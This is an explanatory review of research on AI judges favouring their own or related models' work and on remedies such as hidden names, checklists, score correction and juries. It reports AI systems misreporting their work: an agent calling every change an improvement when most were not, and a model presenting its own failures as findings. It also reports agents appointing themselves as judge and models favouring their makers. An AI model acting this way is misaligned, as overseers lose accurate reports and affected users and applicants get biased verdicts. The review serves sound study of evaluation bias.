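The teacher models did not seem to recognise their own students' answers. When asked to identify a student's answers, they were right between 30% and 53% of the time, roughly what guessing would give. A small program trained to tell the three groups of students apart was right 82% of the time, so the answers did differ in recognisable ways.

To identify the mark, the team had another model rewrite the answers while keeping their meaning. For the GPT and Gemini pair, in a new run with a later Gemini model as judge, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting removed the style, to 9.8% when it removed the formatting, and to 11.2% when it changed only the wording. In the main experiment, the bias was smallest on mathematics, where a right answer leaves little room for taste, and larger on writing and programming.

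The comparisons so far involve only models, but Li and colleagues also used pairs of answers that people had already compared. In each pair, one answer came from a model they counted as a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They measured how often GPT-4 chose the student's answer when people preferred the other one, and how often it chose the other answer when people preferred the student's. The first rate was 17.8 percentage points higher. Since each rate counts only the cases where that mistake was possible, random mistakes should have produced about the same rate for both. This is the best evidence that teacher models rate their students' answers too highly.

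The effect may also have reached a public ranking. AlpacaEval, which used a version of GPT-4 as its judge, placed three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena did, and GPT-4 itself one place higher. LMArena ranks models by human votes. Four models are too few to prove much, and the two rankings differ in other ways. The harder problem is that developers seldom say whose text they trained their models on, so someone choosing a judge may be unable to tell which of the models it will evaluate were trained on its text.

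### Strangers that make the same mistakes

Even a judge with no family tie to a model and no part in its training may share its errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out to measure how alike two models are by how often they choose the same answer to multiple-choice questions. Raw agreement is misleading, because two models that are nearly always right will nearly always agree. They therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

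**Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. They would pick the same wrong option on a third of that 4%, which adds 1.3%, so chance agreement is about 65.3%. If the models agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is (80 − 65.3) ÷ (100 − 65.3), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in every option.

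The team then asked 39 models 8,707 hard questions, once with answer choices and once without. Nine models, some of them also among the 39, judged whether the answers given without choices were right or wrong, without using an answer key. The judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score.

Accuracy explains part of that correlation, because capable judges resemble capable models, which give better answers. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for each model's accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine. The adjustment uses accuracy on the multiple-choice version, so it won't be perfect if some models do better without options. The distortion can be large. Qwen2.5 72B passed 71% of the answers from its small relative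 Qwen2.5 7B, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen 41%.

Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias", after interviewers' tendency to prefer candidates like themselves. Shared mistakes would be enough to explain the result without the social preference this comparison suggests, since judges tend to favour answers they agree with.

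Choosing more capable judges may not help, because Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reached the same conclusion by counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This overlap was substantially higher for accurate models and for models that shared a developer or a base architecture. Some of the overlap may come from the questions, since a wrong option that is close to the right one will especially attract good models, even if they have nothing else in common.

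Newer judges show the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", a cheaper and faster type of judge. The two types agreed with each other more than either agreed with the human labels. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the decision models, and the overlap remained with each company's more expensive models. According to the study, possible causes include shared training, reading criteria too literally and disagreement among the human raters, but its data cannot distinguish between them.

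Pombal and colleagues isolated shared errors by looking at tests that all twelve of their models had failed, so any verdict of "pass" had to be a mistake. Five judges from five families agreed with one another more than chance predicts, which means they wrongly passed some of the same work. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.31 on instructions and 0.15 on code, though the figure for instructions rests on only 60 cases.

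A developer who avoids the author's relatives therefore gets a more independent judge, but by an unknown amount. The developer can at least measure similarity before the judging starts, by giving the candidates questions with known answers and comparing their mistakes. This is a much more precise guide to similarity than the company name.

### Does a model favour the company that made it?

Unlike its models, a developer has money and a reputation to lose. A model that spoke well of its developer, or steered work towards it, would serve the developer's interests even if the model had none of its own.

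*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found that, in simple word-association tasks, widely used models overwhelmingly matched positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than with those of competitors. But these associations don't necessarily affect the advice a model gives.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested models in a setting closer to ordinary use. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss them. They used 25 requests, such as asking whether the article was fair, how it reflected on the chief executive, and whether the user should boycott the company. Other language models then scored how favourable each reply was to the company, from 1 to 5. Finke and Casper had published their hypotheses and methods beforehand,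 which makes it harder to pick out a chance result afterwards.

Some models are more positive than others about everything, and some scandals are worse than others. The analysis allows for both. In simplified form:

favourability = average + the model's general tone + the mildness of the story + *θ* (the extra when the story is about the model's own maker)

The full version also adjusts for the wording of the request and for the model that did the scoring. A *θ* of 1 would mean a model was as favourable as possible about its maker and as unfavourable as possible about every other company. The highest values were 0.148 for xAI's models, 0.082 for DeepSeek's, 0.047 for Anthropic's and 0.036 for OpenAI's, all far too strong to be chance. The values for Alibaba, Meta and Google were between −0.011 and 0.004, and none differed reliably from zero.

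On the five-point scale, xAI's figure equals about 0.6 of a point and OpenAI's about 0.14. A user reading one reply would not notice a difference of that size, though some replies differed by much more. In one, Grok 4.3 discussed a report that Grok had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza. It advised the user to change nothing and counted xAI's quick response in the company's favour.

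A keyword search of replies from Anthropic's models found possible doubts about whether the story was genuine in 22% of those about Anthropic, compared with 9% of those about other companies. Many of the stories were too recent for the models to know about, but adjusting for that barely changed the results. Claude models were also the only ones that told users about their connection to the company. In a rare case of something close to recusal, Claude Opus 4.7 declined to answer a user's question about boycotting Anthropic because it had "an obvious conflict of interest".

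At each of the four companies, the newest model was among the least partial. This could be a real improvement, but most of the differences were within the margin of error, and newer models may be better at noticing when they are being tested. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might have trained the partiality in on purpose, or produced it by accident, for instance by training on its employees' writing, or that a model might have developed it by itself. They have no evidence that favours one of these explanations over the others.

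### From commentator to judge

The same study found no sign that the models doing the scoring treated stories about their own makers differently. The largest value was 0.016, for Alibaba, and none was statistically significant. This is reassuring about the main result, but it is weaker evidence about judges in general. The models were scoring how favourable a reply was to a company, and it is hard to say how a judge biased towards its maker would have scored differently. The study's check also did not test whether judges preferred replies written by their makers' models.

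Experiments with false labels come closer to answering that question, and they find little bias. *The Quiet Bundling*, a Substack post about coding agents (models that write and run programs for a user), describes a test with 25 pieces of code that were labeled as written by Claude, Codex or a human, or had no author named. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, graded code labeled Claude and code labeled Codex about equally. GPT-5.3, running in OpenAI's Codex, graded code labeled Codex only slightly higher than code labeled Claude. Both models gave their highest grades to code labeled as human-written.

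*Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a small difference in a similar test. Reviewers chose whether to accept a piece of code or test it first, and only the author's name changed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was more cautious whenever the code carried a name, but the increase was smallest when the name was that of an OpenAI model.

Models favour their makers more when they choose or recommend a product. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank competing models for various jobs, and compared the rankings with benchmark results. The models placed their own companies' products an average of 0.2 positions too high, or one place in every five rankings. Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to which product suits a given job, so an error that small could have causes other than bias.

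The same two coding agents showed a much stronger bias in another experiment from *The Quiet Bundling*, in which they had to appoint a model as judge in 30 invented situations, such as certifying an election or settling a contract dispute. With a free choice, both appointed their own model almost every time. When told that a competitor had been rated more reliable in a recent benchmark, Codex usually appointed the competitor, but Claude still appointed itself in 92% of cases.

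The researchers then ran the same Claude model without Claude Code, the program that normally surrounds it and supplies extra instructions, and it appointed itself in only 7% of cases. The result was similar in a parallel experiment, where the agents chose which company's AI service a program should use. Claude's written reasoning in that experiment suggested a possible reason. It cited an item in Claude Code's instructions about building with Anthropic's tools as a reason to choose Anthropic, although the item only described when to use a particular guide.

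So Claude showed no favour when it graded code with its maker's name on it, but it almost always chose its maker's model as the grader. In *Caperton*, Kennedy objected to a man choosing the judge in his own cause, and here the choice is made inside a program that the user may never read. A developer who asks an agent to build an evaluation should name the judge in the request and check that the finished code uses it.

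## What happens when a model's verdict on itself counts?

In most of these experiments, the researchers only recorded the judge's choice, and nothing else depended on it. In ordinary use, a verdict usually has consequences. A draft goes out, a model's training changes, an applicant gets an interview, or a company publishes a figure. How much harm a bias does then depends largely on whether the result is checked against anything besides the model's opinion.

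### Revising until satisfied

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, as they revised their own work up to ten times. One task was to translate sentences into English from Yoruba, Igbo, Javanese and Armenian. In each round, the model listed the errors in its latest version and wrote a new one, then kept the new version only if it gave that version a higher score. A perfect translation scored 0. Each minor error took off 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25.

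GPT-4 was given a Yoruba sentence to translate in which a speaker says that some four-month-old mice used to be diabetic and no longer are. Its first translation described four rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes. A human marker and GPT-4 both gave this −11. Over the next two rounds, GPT-4 changed "at this point" to "currently" and then to "presently", but left the errors about the rats in place. The human marker gave these versions −12 and −11, while GPT-4 gave them −10 and 0, the mark for a perfect translation.

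A graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models before the revisions and 50 after ten rounds. GPT-4's scores for its own work started 8.1 points above the student's and ended 14.6 points above. Gemini's gap grew from 9.6 to 17.6 points, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. None of the three had measurably improved its translations. An automatic measure found the revisions more fluent and easier to understand, but they were no more accurate.

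Some of this inflation would occur even with an impartial outside judge who was as bad at Yoruba as the model. Suppose the revisions never change the quality, and the judge's score is equally likely to be 2 points too low, exactly right, or 2 points too high. A single score is right on average, but a model that scores its first draft and ten revisions and keeps the highest-scoring version will almost certainly keep one that it overrates by 2 points.

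One of the team's tests suggests that a model's own wording affects its scores. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated translations by a separate system. When each model paraphrased those translations, it scored the paraphrases more generously relative to their quality, mainly because they were worse than the originals but the models rated them as better.

The translations did improve when the criticism came from a program with access to the correct version. The program pointed out errors without correcting them, and GPT-4 needed only two rounds to bring the sentence about the mice to a human-assigned score of −1. Because the program had the correct version, this is better evidence that knowing the answer helps than that outside criticism helps.

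### When the score becomes the reward

A bad revision spoils one answer, but a bad reward changes every answer the model writes afterwards. Suppose a model uses a confident tone in 10% of its answers, and its judge likes that tone enough for each round of training to multiply the odds of a confident answer by 1.2:

**Odds after *n* rounds = starting odds × 1.2ⁿ**

After one round, about 12% of the answers are confident, which few people would notice. The share reaches 41% after ten rounds and 81% after twenty. Real training is more complicated, partly because a judge that is a copy of the model may change along with it.

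Wenda Xu and colleagues examined the first step of such training, in which a model writes several answers and picks its favourite. Llama 2 7B overrated its Yoruba translations by an average of 8.8 points when it wrote only one, 14.1 when it picked its favourite of four, and 20.9 when it picked its favourite of 32, close to the maximum of 25. A larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that the model badly overrates. The team didn't train the models on their choices, so the experiment shows how poor the training material would be, but not how training on it would affect them.

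Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small Qwen model with 2 billion parameters on rewards it gave itself. The model answered 2,400 questions, mostly about itself, such as whether it had feelings. After each answer, the researchers asked it for a reward from 0 to 9, without giving it any criteria. In 30 runs, they also told the model that it was being trained and could use the chance to shape itself. In another 30, they only asked for the reward.

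All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same questions in the same order, but they produced very different models. Some claimed human feelings, one type became a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. One model answered with "Here is a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10", although the scale stopped at 9.

The training rewarded an answer for scoring higher than the 15 other answers to the same question. It did not reward the model for scoring generously, because the reply containing the score only had to give a valid number. An answer that praises itself can outscore the others without addressing the question, and training then makes such self-praise more common.

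Zhong calls this mostly a toy project and did not test which parts of the design mattered. The model is tiny by current standards, and few of the questions had a right answer that could have corrected the runs. The variety of outcomes suggests that the training amplified chance differences between runs more than it amplified any fixed preference in the model.

Using questions with right answers does not solve the problem if the model also writes the questions. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied models that train on mathematics problems they have made up. The performance of these models can collapse after several rounds. Invalid problems became more common from round to round, and a filter that selected problems by how consistently the model answered them raised the share of invalid ones in the training data. A model can give the same answer every time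 to a question that makes no sense. As part of their solution, the team checked for repeated problems with a frozen copy of the original model, which can't change during training.

### An agent that reported progress every time

An agent working alone for hours has to decide repeatedly whether its last step helped. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, asked an agent to increase sign-ups on a small website. A program simulated the visitors, who responded to things like the number of steps, the size of the page and whether it had a clear button. The agent could not access this program or see its figures directly.

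The researchers compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change, with three runs of each. In each run, the agent made six changes, one after another, and explained each one. It described all 54 changes as improvements, but in 56% of cases sign-ups had stayed the same or fallen.

| Basis for keeping a change | Unhelpful changes kept | Helpful changes kept | Highest sign-ups reached | Sign-ups at the end |
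|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files and the changes | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The number of simulated sign-ups | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The site started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups. The last row has a perfect record because the rule kept a change only if sign-ups rose.

In one run under the first arrangement, the agent removed two steps from the sign-up process, rewrote the landing page and removed another step, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. It then added a line about other customers, an email box and a testimonial. All three are standard marketing advice, but each reduced sign-ups, which fell to 91. The agent reported all six changes as improvements. On average, runs that relied on such reports lost 19% of the best result they had reached.

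The stronger model in the second row had not made the changes it was judging. Its instructions were to demand evidence and reject changes by default, and they included a warning about decorative additions. It still kept 4 of the 10 unhelpful changes and rejected 3 of the 8 helpful ones. It could read everything the agent had written, but it had no information about how the simulated visitors would react.

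Park and Choi then set a task with five requirements that anyone could check by looking at the page, such as an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text. This time the stronger model made no mistakes. The agent's own reports were as uninformative as before, and half of the changes kept because of those reports achieved nothing. Letting a different model decide therefore solved the problem when that model had the facts, but helped only partly when it didn't.

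This is a preliminary study with three runs per arrangement and invented visitors, whose reactions may not resemble those of real ones. For example, the agent removed the step in which users confirm their email address, and the simulator counted seven extra sign-ups. The stronger model rejected the change because it would only add unverified accounts, and many website owners would agree. The study can't show that the agent favoured its own work, since the agent never assessed another agent's changes, but it does show that an agent's report of progress can be worthless as evidence, whatever the cause.

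### Applicants who write their own résumés

In the examples so far, a bad verdict harms the model's developer or user, but in hiring it harms applicants, who had no say in the choice of judge. Many applicants now use a language model to polish their résumés, and many employers use one to screen them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested what happens when both use the same model.

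The study started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models became common. Seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, each wrote their own versions, then compared résumés as an employer's screening tool might. After controlling for the quality of the content, the study found a bias of 67% to 82% against human-written résumés in the major models, with GPT-4o above 80%. These figures are presumably margins, so an unbiased judge would score zero.

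The team simulated hiring in 24 occupations to estimate the effect on applicants. An applicant who used the same model as the employer was 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than an equally qualified one with a human-written résumé. If the second applicant had a 10% chance, the first would have about a 12% to 16% chance. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales, accounting and finance, and smaller in agriculture, the arts and the motor trade.

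Applicants who used a different model were not consistently worse off. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own résumés to Llama's by 69% and to GPT-4o's by 28%, but GPT-4o and Llama showed no consistent preference between their own résumés and those of other models. GPT-4o had the strongest bias against human-written résumés but no clear bias against those written by other models. This looks more like a general preference for machine-polished prose than a preference for its own, and applicants who used no model are the most clearly disadvantaged.

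Some of the advantage could be deserved, since a model may well write more clearly than the applicant did, and controls for quality are never perfect. But employers read résumés to learn about applicants. Rewriting an accountant's résumé with a model doesn't change the accountant's skills, so even an accurate preference for the better-written version can mislead the employer.

The shortlisting figures come from a simulation, not from real hiring decisions. If the effect is similar in practice, applicants have a reason to find out which model an employer uses and write their résumés with it. Jiannan Xu and colleagues warn that the style of the dominant models could then become entrenched. Applicants would also struggle to challenge the bias, because rejection letters rarely name the screening software or explain why another résumé ranked higher.

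### What developers report about their own models

Developers also use their models to produce evidence about those models. Anthropic's *Economic primitives* report (2026) describes how people used Claude in November 2025. Anthropic got its figures, including those on how successful Claude had been, by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. This intrudes less on customers' privacy than having staff read the conversations, but Claude may overlook its own mistakes.

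In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate, based on ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. A modest bias in the ratings probably can't explain such a large increase, but the 26% figure is less certain. Experiments on self-preference are only a rough guide to this bias, because they measure how models compare answers, while the estimate depends on how models assign credit for joint work.

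Outsiders can do little to check such a figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how far AI is speeding up its own development, and that doing so requires direct evidence from inside AI companies. That is a fair point, but it leaves the public dependent on figures from a company that built the model, sells it, and chose the rater. The company could have an interest in either a high or a low figure, since a high one may impress investors and alarm regulators.

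Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used the slower method of having people mark the work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They marked the results against the criteria they would apply to an employee, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came top with an average of 65%. If a person had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

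One of Astra's mistakes shows why this kind of work needs an independent reader. In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra limited the length of their replies so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A judge that read only Astra's report would have had little reason to doubt that finding.

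A second round in November covered six models, including two newer ones. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of them met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. If Epoch had let the models grade the work, it might have concluded that they were ready to take over some of these tasks.

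Agents also fall well short of human researchers and professionals in other tests. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, even after experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". This result is consistent with Anthropic's 26%, because a model can lead much routine research without being able to invent a new method.

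In the Remote Labor Index, people compare AI agents' work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. Progress is therefore also rapid when humans do the marking, though it starts from a much lower base than most benchmark scores would suggest.

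Human marking doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Epoch's staff judged whether a machine could do their own jobs, by standards they had set themselves, and they decided that the human work was better. But they do seem willing to rule against themselves. They dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

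## Do hidden names, checklists and panels remove the bias?

Human marking of the kind Epoch used is slow, so most developers will keep a language model as the judge and try to make it fairer. They can hide who wrote each answer, tell the judge what to look for, adjust its scores afterwards, or add more judges. Researchers have tested several of these remedies, and each left some of the bias in place.

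### Hiding the names

Exam boards hide candidates' names from markers, and developers can easily do the same for language models. Ansari and colleagues hid the names in their main experiment on medical answers, and the average bias was still +1.22 places. They repeated the judging on 200 of the questions with the author's name on every answer. The bias on those questions fell slightly, from +1.24 places to +1.15 (a change of −0.094, 95% confidence interval −0.148 to −0.040), whereas it should have grown if the names caused it.

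Hiding the names didn't reduce the bias, and may have raised it by about 8%. A judge that sees its own name may hold back a little from favoring itself, though the experiment can't show why the bias was lower with names visible. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *UDA* that earlier work found the same pattern in large models and the opposite in small ones.

Hiding names is still worthwhile, because it takes no real effort and labels can sway a judge in other ways, as "optimal defender" did in the cybersecurity study. Disguising the writing is harder. In Mahbub and Feng's study, substituting synonyms removed only a little of the bias, and paraphrasing increased it.

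### Giving the judge a checklist

Ansari's judges also scored the answers on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. In another test, the team removed the criteria and asked the judges to rank the answers to 100 questions on overall quality alone. The average bias was +1.26 places, practically the same as before, and seven of the eight judges still clearly favoured their own answers. The rankings with and without criteria placed the same answer higher in 91.5% of pairs.

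But the judges could score an answer low on all five criteria and still rank it first, so the test shows only that criteria do little to reduce the bias when judges are free to ignore them.

Pombal and colleagues tested stricter checklists, in which the marks on each criterion decide the result. On requests with simple instructions, nine open models showed much less self-preference when they marked answers against a checklist than when they picked the better of two answers. The team suggests that a judge can identify its own answer more easily when it sees a rival's next to it. But the checklist was no better than asking for a single overall score, and marking one criterion at a time produced slightly more bias than marking them all together.

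The bias also varies with the criteria. On HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, judges favoured their own answers most on criteria about communication, global health and emergency referrals, and relatively little on whether an answer followed instructions. This is worrying because whether a chatbot tells someone to go to hospital matters more than whether it keeps to a word limit. Making every criterion objective is not enough to remove the bias, since GPT-5 was still lenient towards its own code.

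### Five choices instead of one

Yang and colleagues still had the judge compare two answers, but told it to choose the better one on each of relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before giving a verdict. The idea is that a familiar feature, such as a style of formatting, can affect one overall impression more easily than five separate choices. They tested this on four models that had favoured their own answers in pairs of equal quality, and report an average reduction in bias of 31.5%.

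Most of the 31.5% average reduction came from one model, LongCat-Flash-Chat. Its bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09, which is still just above the team's 0.08 threshold for substantial bias. The other three models must therefore have improved by less than a fifth on average. One of them, Gemma 3 12B, had also failed the team's test of whether a model can judge at all.

The paper also leaves unclear what the judges did differently. It describes the verdict as a majority of the five choices, but its printed instructions ask for a final decision on overall quality and limit the judge's reply to one letter. The five choices never appear in the reply, so nobody can count them or check that the judge made them. A developer using this method should have the judge write down all five choices and have a script count them.

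Yang and colleagues also asked the judges to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. This sometimes raised the bias slightly, in line with the mixed results in the reruns by Roytburg's team.

### Correcting the judge from outside

If a judge's favour is predictable, a developer could let it judge as usual and correct the results. Zhang and colleagues do this with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player's rating changes after each game:

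**New rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)**

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how much one comparison can change the rating. In the ordinary version, *K* is 32, so a model that beats an equally rated rival gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points. In the corrected version, a small neural network sets *K* for each comparison and can replace the 1 with a smaller number. It bases both on how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same question. If the winning answer closely resembles the judge's, the network might set *K* to 10 and the result to 0.7, and the model would gain 10 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 2 points for the same win.

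The network learns without human verdicts. Zhang and colleagues had ten models from the GPT-4o generation judge one another's answers, and trained the network to move each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten. Before the correction, judges rated their own answers between 21% lower and 56% higher than the other judges did. Afterwards the range was 15% lower to 4% higher.

On 100 new questions with human verdicts, the correction raised the average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ones from 0.65 to 0.81. But the plain average of the ten judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.89, so a developer who can afford to run all ten would do better to average them. The correction is more useful to a developer who can afford to train it once but wants to run only one judge afterward.

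One variation shows why agreement is a risky goal. When the team retrained the network without information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with one another even more closely, but their correlation with the human ratings fell to 0.51, well below its level without any correction. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if most judges share a bias, pulling all of them towards the average could reinforce it.

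Activation steering alters the numbers that a judge model computes as it processes text, in this case to suppress its preference for its own work. Dani Roytburg and colleagues proposed it as a remedy in 2025, and Pombal's team cites it as one of the more intricate methods that may be necessary because careful test design isn't enough. It requires access to the model's internals, which outside users of a commercial model don't have. Most of a strong model's votes for its own answers are correct, so steering could also suppress deserved votes, and anyone who uses it needs to measure how many it removes.

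### One model in several roles

Courts get a fairer hearing by giving the case for and the case against to different people. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, proposes doing this with a single model, or close relatives, playing four roles:

- The examiner lists the facts about a piece of work and may not score it.
- The advocate argues for the highest score those facts support.
- The challenger argues the opposite case. If it proves certain serious faults, fixed limits on the score apply automatically.
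- The adjudicator checks both arguments against the list of facts, explains its reasoning and then gives the scores.

The proposal is a response to lenient judges. One judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that kept claiming memory without releasing it and would eventually crash. A human expert gave it 1. Under the proposed rules, a fault like that would cap the score at 2, however well the advocate argued.

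Wahi has not tested the design, so nobody knows how much bias it would leave. Its obvious weakness is that the other three roles have to argue from the examiner's list, so if the model misses a fault as examiner, it is unlikely to raise it as challenger. The roles imitate Yale's three distinct persons, but the same model plays all of them and has the same blind spots in each.

Wahi's evidence for fixed checks is better, because it comes from systems that were in use. One model there repeatedly suggested changes to another model's instructions, and a third reviewed each change. Simple programs could reject a change regardless of the review, for instance if it made too many edits at once. The systems also measured performance after each change and undid the change if performance fell. Over about fifty rounds, they rejected or reversed 13 changes. The reviewer had approved six of these, including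 one that cut the pass rate on a set of tests from 88.9% to 33.3%.

This shows that a reviewer in a separate role can approve a harmful change after reading it carefully. It does not show that the reviewer favoured work from its own model family, because all the models came from one family and Wahi did not measure self-preference. Wahi concludes that fixed checks should be able to overrule a model's approval, and that models should never be able to overrule those checks. This is sensible, but it only works where a fixed check exists.

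### Adding judges

*Replacing Judges with Juries*, a 2024 paper by Pat Verga and colleagues, proposed using a jury of different models instead of a single judge. Pombal and colleagues cite it as evidence that such juries are more accurate and less prone to self-preference. They then tested their own committee, which combined the largest model from each of five families and decided by majority vote.

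The table compares each judge's self-preference ratio (1 means no favour) with the same ratio for the committee's verdicts on that judge's work.

| Member | Code: judging alone | Code: committee | Instructions: judging alone | Instructions: committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
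| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

On code, the committee clearly lowered the ratio for every member except Qwen. It was still about four times as likely to overlook a failure in GPT-5's code as in an unrelated model's. On instructions, most ratios fell a little, but none by more than chance could explain.

GPT-5's vote for itself can't fully explain that figure. A pass needs three of the five votes, so at least two models from other families must have made the same mistake. Part of the rest is probably because GPT-5's bugs are harder to spot. This would also explain why the ratios for Llama and Gemma fell below 0.5, since the rest of the committee can easily spot bugs from weaker coding models.

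Pombal and colleagues' committee results suggest that the improvement depends on having enough judges from other families to outvote the author. They credit it mainly to the inclusion of accurate judges, but their analysis of 2,497 possible committees doesn't support this. That analysis is weaker evidence than the committee results because it compares each committee's make-up with the self-preference its members show when they judge alone. Even by that measure, committees with more accurate members had more self-preference.

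A panel can also show which criteria to distrust. On the simple instructions, self-preference fell when the team dropped the criteria on which judges often disagreed. But some of those criteria may be important but hard to judge, so it would be better to have a person judge them than to drop them.

### What recusal changes on a panel

Averaging dilutes a biased vote, and the figures from Ansari's team show by how much. If one of eight judges wrote the answer and ranks it 1.22 places higher than the other seven do on average, the panel's average moves by 1.22 ÷ 8, or about 0.15 places. If two judges come from the author's model family and rank the answer 1.27 places higher than the other six do, the average moves by 2 × 1.27 ÷ 8, or about 0.32 places.

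Shifts of this size can change a close ranking. With all eight judges voting, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth in the medical study with an average place of 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 with 4.39. Leaving out each model's verdict on its own answer changes Sonnet's average to 4.47 and Sol's to 4.67, which puts Sonnet ahead. A benchmark with Sol as the only judge would have distorted the result much more, since Sol gave its own answers an average place of 1.7.

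If all eight judges favoured themselves equally, the effects would cancel out, because each model would gain from its own vote exactly what it lost from the other seven. Sol came out ahead because its bias was more than four times Sonnet's. The effects don't cancel for a model with no vote on the panel. For example, a small company's model competing against the eight judges loses a little on every ballot and has no gain from its own vote to offset the loss.

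Removing a judge's vote for its own answer still leaves some bias in a ranking. When Sol moves its own answer up by 2.94 places, it pushes the other seven down by about 0.42 places each, and those lower ranks still count. The effect is only about 0.06 places when averaged over each answer's seven remaining judges. A developer can avoid it entirely by having each judge rank only the answers it didn't write. Excluding models related to the author as well would leave six judges for each answer in this study, but the developer would first have to know which models are related.

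Recusal doesn't correct for preferences that all the judges share. In the medical study, an answer twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places higher, after controlling for who wrote it, who judged it and the order of the answers. That is slightly more than the average advantage a model gave its own answer. Some of the longer answers were no doubt better, but if the judges prefer length itself, replacing one judge with another won't remove that bias.

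### When the whole panel is wrong

How far a panel's unanimous verdict can be trusted depends on whether its members make different mistakes. Rhodes (2026) tested this in *Not Self-Decidable* by asking four models from three companies to sort the conditions found in rules into two types. A fixed check can settle some conditions, such as whether a firm kept its logs for 24 months. Others need judgement, such as whether a disclosure was adequate.

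The four models tended to err in opposite directions on text from financial and AI regulation. GPT-4o too often classified conditions as needing judgement, while Llama 3.1 too often classified them as needing only a fixed check. The models were therefore seldom all wrong together, and when they all agreed that a fixed check was enough, they were right 97% of the time.

Four models from competing companies judged 73 conditions from the rules for an AI agent that handles credit, and all four leaned towards saying that a check would be enough. They agreed on this for 41 conditions and were wrong about seven of them, so their unanimous verdicts were right only 83% of the time. The sample is small and the study is not about self-preference, but it shows that a panel of models from different companies can all make the same mistake.

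One of the agent's rules forbids it to record a customer's consent unless the customer has explicitly given it. A program can't check this by reading the consent field in the record, because the agent fills in that field itself and the program would only confirm what the agent wrote. If a panel approved such a check, the agent would be judge in its own cause even if no judge on the panel favoured it.

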